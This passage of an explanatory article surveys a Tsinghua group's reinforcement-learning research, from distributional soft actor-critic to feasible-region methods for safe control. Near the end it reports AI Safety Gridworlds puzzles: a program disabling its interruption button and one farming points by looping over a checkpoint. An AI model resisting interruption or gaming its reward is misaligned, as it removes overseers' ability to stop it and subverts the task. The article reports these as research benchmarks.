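The original method was sometimes unstable in training, and engineers had to rescale the rewards for each task. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published in an IEEE journal in 2025) made three changes. First, when updating $Q$, the new version (DSAC-T) replaces a randomly drawn future return with its average, which removes much of the noise. Second, it replaces the original's single critic with two, each of which learns a return distribution, and uses the distribution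 with the lower average. This tends to make estimates slightly too low, but the policy usually avoids undervalued actions, so those errors spread less than overestimates would.

The third change deals with the scale of the rewards. When learning $\sigma$, the original method clipped any return more than 20 points from the average, whether typical returns were in the tens or the thousands. DSAC-T sets the limit at three times the average $\sigma$. It also multiplies the critic's updates by the average $\sigma^2$ so that they don't all shrink when rewards are large.

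Duan and colleagues tested DSAC-T on 12 tasks, with five training runs for each. The table gives average scores for six of them.

| Task | DSAC-T | Original version | SAC | Best of four other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 10,829 | 9,074 | 9,335 | 6,869 |
| Ant | 7,086 | 6,862 | 6,427 | 6,203 |
| Hopper | 3,688 | 3,098 | 3,551 | 3,176 |
| Swimmer | 138 | 84 | 140 | 146 |
| Bipedal walker, hard course | 77 | −31 | −14 | −1 |
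| Car racing from images | 903 | 890 | −12 | 776 |

DSAC-T is clearly better than the original method, though the claim that it matches or beats every competitor on every task is false for Swimmer. The results also cast some doubt on the earlier paper's finding that the original method beat SAC by 20% on the humanoid task, because this time the original method scored slightly lower than SAC. The two studies used different versions of the task and different network sizes, so the earlier advantage may have depended on the set-up.

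The value estimates also became more accurate. On Hopper, the original overestimated values by 2,172 on average, while DSAC-T underestimated them by 7. DSAC-T took about as long to train as SAC. Duan and colleagues also used DSAC-T to control a real wheeled robot.

Jingliang Duan and Yang Guan contributed equally to the first of these papers. Bo Cheng, a colleague of Li's in the vehicle school, co-wrote both. By the time of the second, Duan had moved to the University of Science and Technology Beijing, and its co-authors included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

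### Reinforcement learning as optimal control

Li's move to RL was less of a break with his earlier work than it might seem. Li (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision and Optimal Control*, a textbook from Springer, set out to explain how the two fields connect. A basic link is dynamic programming, which splits a long control problem into the present step and everything after it:

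$$V(x)=\min_u\left[l(x,u)+V(f(x,u))\right].$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $l$ the cost of this step and $f(x,u)$ the next state. $V$ is the lowest total cost achievable from a state. In the car-following example, the best braking now minimises this step's cost plus the lowest total cost achievable from the resulting gap and speeds. RL can use networks to approximate $V$ and the best action.

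Engineers often call this approach approximate dynamic programming (ADP), especially when they know $f$. According to the bookseller Fishpond, chapter 9 of the textbook covers ADP with state constraints, and later chapters cover deep RL and advanced topics. Li teaches his graduate course, "Reinforcement Learning and Control", in English, and had written lecture notes with that title by 2020.

The group's open-source software, GOPS, reflects the same view. The name stands for "general optimal control problem solver", and a 2023 paper presents it as a tool for autonomous driving and industrial control. GOPS includes standard RL algorithms as well as the group's own. Duan and colleagues used it to run DSAC-T and all its competitors with similar networks and settings. This makes the comparison more even, but the competitors' scores depend on the group's own implementations.

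### Smoother policies and other machines

Some of the group's later work addresses a weakness seen in the road test. When Guan and colleagues added strong artificial noise to the measurements, the steering commands varied more and the car swayed, though it remained stable. A network can turn a small input error into a large change in output. *LipsNet++* (2025) therefore combines a filter and a controller in one policy network, and *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2025) also aims for smoother actions.

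Other papers use a diffusion policy instead of the bell-shaped distribution from which many RL policies draw their actions. A bell-shaped distribution has a single peak, which is awkward when a car could pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of steering left and right is driving straight into it. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so it can represent both options. The group published *Diffusion Actor-Critic with Entropy Regulator* in 2024, then combined this type of policy with its distributional critic in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Diffusion Policy* (2025).

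Li's publication list at Tsinghua University also includes a 2024 paper on landing rockets with RL and a 2025 paper on movement policies that can transfer between different legged robots.

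## Safe reinforcement learning and the feasible region

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it has broken no constraint because it has not hit anything, but even with the hardest braking it will reach the wall at about 9 metres per second. A safety check based only on the car's current distance from the wall would pass this state, although the crash is already unavoidable.

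The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which it can satisfy the constraints at all future times. If a policy always brakes as hard as possible, a state with speed $v$ and distance $d$ to the wall is in its region when $d \ge v^2/16$, so it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared needs at least 50 metres from that speed, so its region is smaller. The maximum feasible region contains every state from which at least one policy can stay safe. In recent work, Li looks for a policy that is safe throughout this maximum region and earns as much reward as possible within it.

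Many safe RL algorithms instead penalise violations or limit their average number. Suppose driving faster earns 2 extra points per trip but raises the chance of a crash by one percentage point. With a penalty of 100 points per crash, driving faster still gains a point on average, so the program learns to do it. A penalty of 300 would prevent this, but the program would still learn to drive faster if that raised the chance of a crash by only half a percentage point.

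The Lagrange multiplier method adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when there are too many violations. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is slow, because each adjustment creates a new RL problem to solve. The method also guarantees nothing until it converges, and violations can rise and fall before then. They also criticise constrained policy optimisation (CPO), another group's method, which tries to enforce the constraint at every update. A randomly initialised policy often can't satisfy the constraint, so CPO stops pursuing reward and only reduces violations.

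### From risk estimates to regions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), an early attempt by Li and his colleagues, used a third network to estimate risk, alongside the usual actor and critic.

The group then worked on control barrier functions. A barrier function $B$ is negative in safe states, and the controller limits how fast $B$ can rise towards zero. If $B$ is −10 and the limit is a tenth of the remaining margin, one step can raise it to at most −9. Engineers often write these functions by hand. For a car-following task, Yang and colleagues used $-10+\Delta s+4.5\,\Delta v$ when the gap was growing, where $\Delta s$ is the excess gap and $\Delta v$ its rate of growth. Engineers have to choose the coefficient 4.5, and a poor choice makes the controller unsafe or too cautious.

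The group began trying to learn such functions in 2021, when Haitong Ma led a paper on generalised barrier functions. In 2022 he worked with Li and Changliu Liu, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, on learning a policy together with the adjustable parameters of a "safety index", a similar measure of danger. Learning a barrier function still requires a way to decide which states are feasible. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods relied on expert demonstrations or the constraint itself to label states as feasible. The constraint alone would label the car 20 metres from the wall as safe.

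*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which Li, Ma and others presented at the ICML conference in 2022, dealt with the region more directly. It defined a policy's feasible set as the states from which following the policy satisfies the constraints forever, and the largest feasible set as the union of these sets over all policies. FISOR, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, extended this idea to offline learning, in which the program learns only from recorded data. Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research co-wrote FISOR and the feasible policy iteration paper.

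### Feasible policy iteration

Policy iteration, a basic method in ordinary RL, alternates between estimating the value of a policy and improving it. Feasible policy iteration (FPI) adds a step that finds the policy's feasible region, so each round has three steps. Yujie Yang and Zhilong Zheng, both doctoral students in Li's group, contributed equally to the FPI paper.

1. **Policy evaluation** computes the value function $V^\pi$ of the current policy $\pi$.
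2. **Region identification** computes a feasibility function $F^\pi$, which is zero inside the policy's feasible region and positive outside it.
3. **Policy improvement** updates the policy with one rule inside the region and another outside it.

One possible feasibility function is $F^\pi(x)=\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps before the first violation. It works like the discounted sum of violations described earlier, but ignores everything after the first one. The algorithm can calculate it from one state to the next:

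$$F^\pi(x)=c(x)+(1-c(x))\,\gamma F^\pi(x').$$

Here $c(x)$ is 1 if the current state breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and $x'$ is the next state.

Outside the region, the new policy takes the action that makes $F^\pi(x')$ as small as possible, which delays the violation or avoids it. Inside the region, it solves

$$\max_u\left[r(x,u)+\gamma V^\pi(x')\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in X^\pi,$$

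where $X^\pi$ is the current feasible region. It can therefore pursue reward only through actions that keep it in the region.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, under a policy that brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The car needs at least 50 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the wall it is outside this policy's region. The update chooses harder braking, which can stop the car in 25 metres, so this state joins the region. At 60 metres the car is already inside the region, and the update allows it to keep its speed for a tenth of a second, which takes it to 58 metres. At 51 metres, the same action would take the car to 49 metres, outside the region, so the update rules that action out until a later round has enlarged the region.

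Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks from one round to the next, and that the expected reward from states already inside it never falls. They also prove that the largest difference between $F$ and the best possible feasibility function is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each round. This guarantees that at least 90% of the error is gone after 22 rounds when $\gamma=0.9$, and after 230 rounds when $\gamma=0.99$.

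The guarantee about reward is more limited. The policy approaches a reward at least as high as the best available within the starting policy's feasible region, which may be small. The authors reply that any later policy can be treated as the starting policy, so the guarantee improves as the region grows.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, deterministic motion and exact calculations. The first two assumptions do not hold on a road, where speeds and distances vary continuously and other drivers are unpredictable. The calculations are also no longer exact once neural networks replace tables.

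### What happens with neural networks

For continuous tasks, Yang and colleagues combined FPI with SAC, which the group's distributional method had also built on. A network estimates the feasibility function, but its output is rarely exactly zero, so the algorithm treats any state with a value below 0.1 as feasible. The experiments used $\gamma=0.99$, and $0.99^{230}$ is just under 0.1, so a state 230 steps from a crash counts as feasible. Yang and colleagues say this is valid if avoiding violations for a certain number of steps is enough to avoid them forever. That assumption is reasonable for a braking car, which will have stopped by then, but less obviously so for a machine that might be slowly overheating.

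Inside the region, the algorithm adds a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as the feasibility estimate approaches 0.1. This penalty applies before the policy breaks a constraint, unlike the intersection system described earlier, which penalized the policy only afterward. If the estimates were exact, every intermediate policy would stay feasible, but an error in the network can move the boundary.

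The team compared the method with four others on simple control tasks. Runs started from a grid of states where the constraints could be satisfied, and the table shows the percentage that broke a constraint, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI with SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
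| SAC with a handwritten barrier function | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| CPO | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

FPI was the only method without a violation on any task. It earned nearly as much reward as MPC with a long horizon, except in lane keeping, where its advantage over a random policy was about a quarter smaller than MPC's. Among the safe methods, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier earned slightly more reward than FPI in lane keeping, and CPO earned more on the pendulum.

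The percentages are consistent with grids of only about 15 to 24 starting states per task, so these zeros come from a small sample. On four harder tasks, in which simulated robots had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards, Yang and colleagues report "near-zero" violations. That is better than most of the alternatives, but the network version did not achieve the zero violations guaranteed by the proof.

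### What the feasibility tutorial adds to MPC

MPC already had a theory of feasibility. Its central idea, recursive feasibility, is that if the optimiser can find an acceptable plan now, it can also find one at every later step. The theory assumes that the controller's actions solve a particular optimisation problem, so it doesn't cover a partly trained RL policy.

Yang and colleagues, including Li, Masayoshi Tomizuka and Changliu Liu, treat the state, the constraint and the policy separately in their tutorial. They also distinguish the real-world constraint from the one the designer gives the algorithm. The real-world constraint applies forever, but an algorithm can check only a finite number of steps.

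Suppose the designer's constraint for the car 20 metres from the wall is that the gap must stay positive for the next second. Under maximum braking, the car covers 16 metres in that time, so at least one plan satisfies the constraint. The tutorial calls such a state "initially feasible". It is not "endlessly feasible", because a second later the car has 4 metres left and needs 9 to stop. If the constraint is $d \ge v^2/16$ instead, checking the present state and the next is enough, because any state that passes has an action leading to another state that passes.

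Applying the two terms to both states and policies gives four kinds of feasible region, and the paper proves which regions contain which others. Its design rule, based on these results, is to choose a constraint for which the initially and endlessly feasible regions are equal, then make the initially feasible region as large as possible. A feasibility function makes the two regions equal by describing a set that the controller can always stay inside, or by compressing infinitely many future constraints into one. Barrier functions, safety indices and reachability functions are all feasibility functions.

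The theory also separates two causes of failure that look the same from outside, too little training and a poorly chosen constraint or horizon. In the tutorial's emergency-braking example, a policy trained for only 50 training steps satisfies a well-designed constraint at first, then breaks it one step later. At that point the car still has room in front of it, but a real violation is inevitable. After 10,000 training steps, the policy no longer fails. More training would not have helped the short-sighted MPC controller described earlier, which needed a longer horizon or a better constraint.

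The tutorial is mainly a framework and explicitly leaves aside how to find the optimal policy. Yang and colleagues published it in *Foundations and Trends in Systems and Control* in 2026. It is probably the work behind the "Feasibility Guarantee Theory" that Tsinghua University announced that September. The announcement's summary doesn't name a paper, but it presents the construction of constraints as the key to safe RL, and constructing them is also the tutorial's main subject.

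### The safety paradox

A network needs examples of violations to learn where the feasible region ends. If a policy crashes in 10% of training runs, 1,000 runs provide about 100 examples. If the policy improves until it crashes in only 0.1%, they provide about one, and there is a 37% chance of none. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy produces fewer violations, which makes the estimate of the region worse and eventually makes the policy less safe. Ordinary rewards don't have this problem, because a policy that earns more reward also produces more examples of how to earn it.

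Their first theorem concerns an estimate of $F$ from $K$ simulated runs. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps before a violation, the expected relative error is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 runs, a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 20 give a bound of about 9%. If the policy becomes safer and the mean and standard deviation both quadruple, the bound rises to about 490%. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a safer policy has a larger $\sigma$.

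This proves only that the bound gets worse, not that the error does. The bound can be very loose, because its second term doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows, while the actual error of such an average does. The theorems also assume that the expected time before a violation is finite, so a violation must eventually happen. They therefore don't cover a policy that crashes on 1% of trips and completes the rest safely, which is the case that matters most for a nearly safe car. The paradox is plausible there too, because rare events are hard to estimate, but only that general argument and experiments support it.

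*Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper from another group, also found that safety is harder to estimate than reward because constraint signals are sparse. It addressed this part of the problem by extracting more safety information from the available data.

Yang and colleagues collect different data instead. Their algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration, trains a second policy to break the constraint. This policy starts collecting half of the new samples when more than 95% of recent states appear feasible. The algorithm uses the same total number of samples as competing methods, so any improvement comes from better samples.

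The second policy visits dangerous states much more often than the main one would, so the algorithm has to reweight its data. If the main policy would choose an action with probability 0.2 and the second policy chooses it with probability 0.5, the sample gets a weight of 0.4. These weights multiply along a run, so after ten such actions in a row the weight is about 0.0001 and the sample contributes almost nothing. The algorithm therefore keeps the second policy close to the main one. This limits how dangerous the second policy can become, but it also means that the second policy makes mistakes the main policy might make.

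On Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, Yang and colleagues report that their method had the fewest violations of any tested, and that its rewards were competitive or the best. They again treat values below 0.1 as feasible, which is riskier when outcomes are random. A state with a 5% chance of an immediate crash and no danger otherwise has a value of about 0.05, so it would count as feasible. They justify the threshold by assuming a uniform limit on the number of steps before a violation, which excludes this case.

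### Safety during training

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) considers machines that have to learn in the real world because no simulator is accurate enough. Crashes that would be acceptable in a simulator are unacceptable on a road, so every policy used during training must be safe, including the first one.

Their method starts with an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The machine may take an action only if every possible result leaves it with another safe action. The set of permitted state-action pairs is the feasible zone. Suppose engineers know only that a car's brakes can deliver a deceleration of between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car must stay at least 50 metres from a wall ahead. If tests at safe distances show that the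 brakes always deliver at least 7 metres per second squared, the car can approach to about 29 metres and collect new data there.

Other groups had used this cycle before, but Yang, Zheng and Li studied where it stops. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest zone that the current model permits and removing every possibility that data from that zone can rule out. They prove that the zone never shrinks, the uncertainty never grows, and the process reaches an equilibrium where neither can improve the other. Finding every possibility that can be removed is computationally intractable in general, so the practical version uses a quicker test that may miss some. Missing some could leave the zone smaller than necessary, but doesn't make it unsafe.

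The guarantee holds only if the initial model's possible outcomes include what really happens. It also requires a limit on how sharply the machine's behaviour can change between similar states, and the paper proves that the zone could not grow without an assumption of this type. If the limit is too strict, an icy patch could break it, and the model would exclude the resulting skid. If it is too loose, exploration stops early. Model error therefore remains a danger, but engineers can see which assumption protects them from it.

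The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin covered the work in June 2026 under a headline about guaranteeing the safety of RL on real machines, but the experiments it describes were all simulations with two or three state variables. SEE broke no constraint in any of them. In the hardest, steering a unicycle-like vehicle around obstacles, its zone covered 95.78% of the theoretical maximum after ten rounds. Larger problems will be much harder, because a table with ten levels per variable needs 1,000 cells for three variables but $10^{26}$ for the 26 quantities that the group's motorway policy used. The article suggests neural networks and humanoid robots for later research, but networks would bring back the approximation errors that SEE avoids by calculating the zone exactly.

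### Who writes the constraint

All these methods take the constraint as given, and the FPI experiments show how much this leaves to the designer. Four of the tasks were adapted from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small puzzles about unwanted behaviour in AI systems. In one of the original puzzles, a program on its way to a goal may be interrupted, and it can press a button to disable the interruption. DeepMind's researchers wanted the program to leave the button alone, since people need to be able to stop an AI system, but in the version that Yang and colleagues used, it is supposed to press the button.

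FPI learned to satisfy the constraint in this task, as it did in the other three, and would presumably have learned the opposite rule just as well. Another puzzle, a boat race, originally tested whether a program would collect points by moving back and forth over the same checkpoint instead of finishing the course. Yang and colleagues counted this as a constraint violation, so a person had identified the loophole before the algorithm started learning.

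Collisions are easier to define, so driving is a more natural use for this work. But a constraint on the distance to other road users still depends on measuring that distance correctly. If the car's sensors miss a cyclist, the state may appear to be well inside the feasible region, and the policy will act as if it were.
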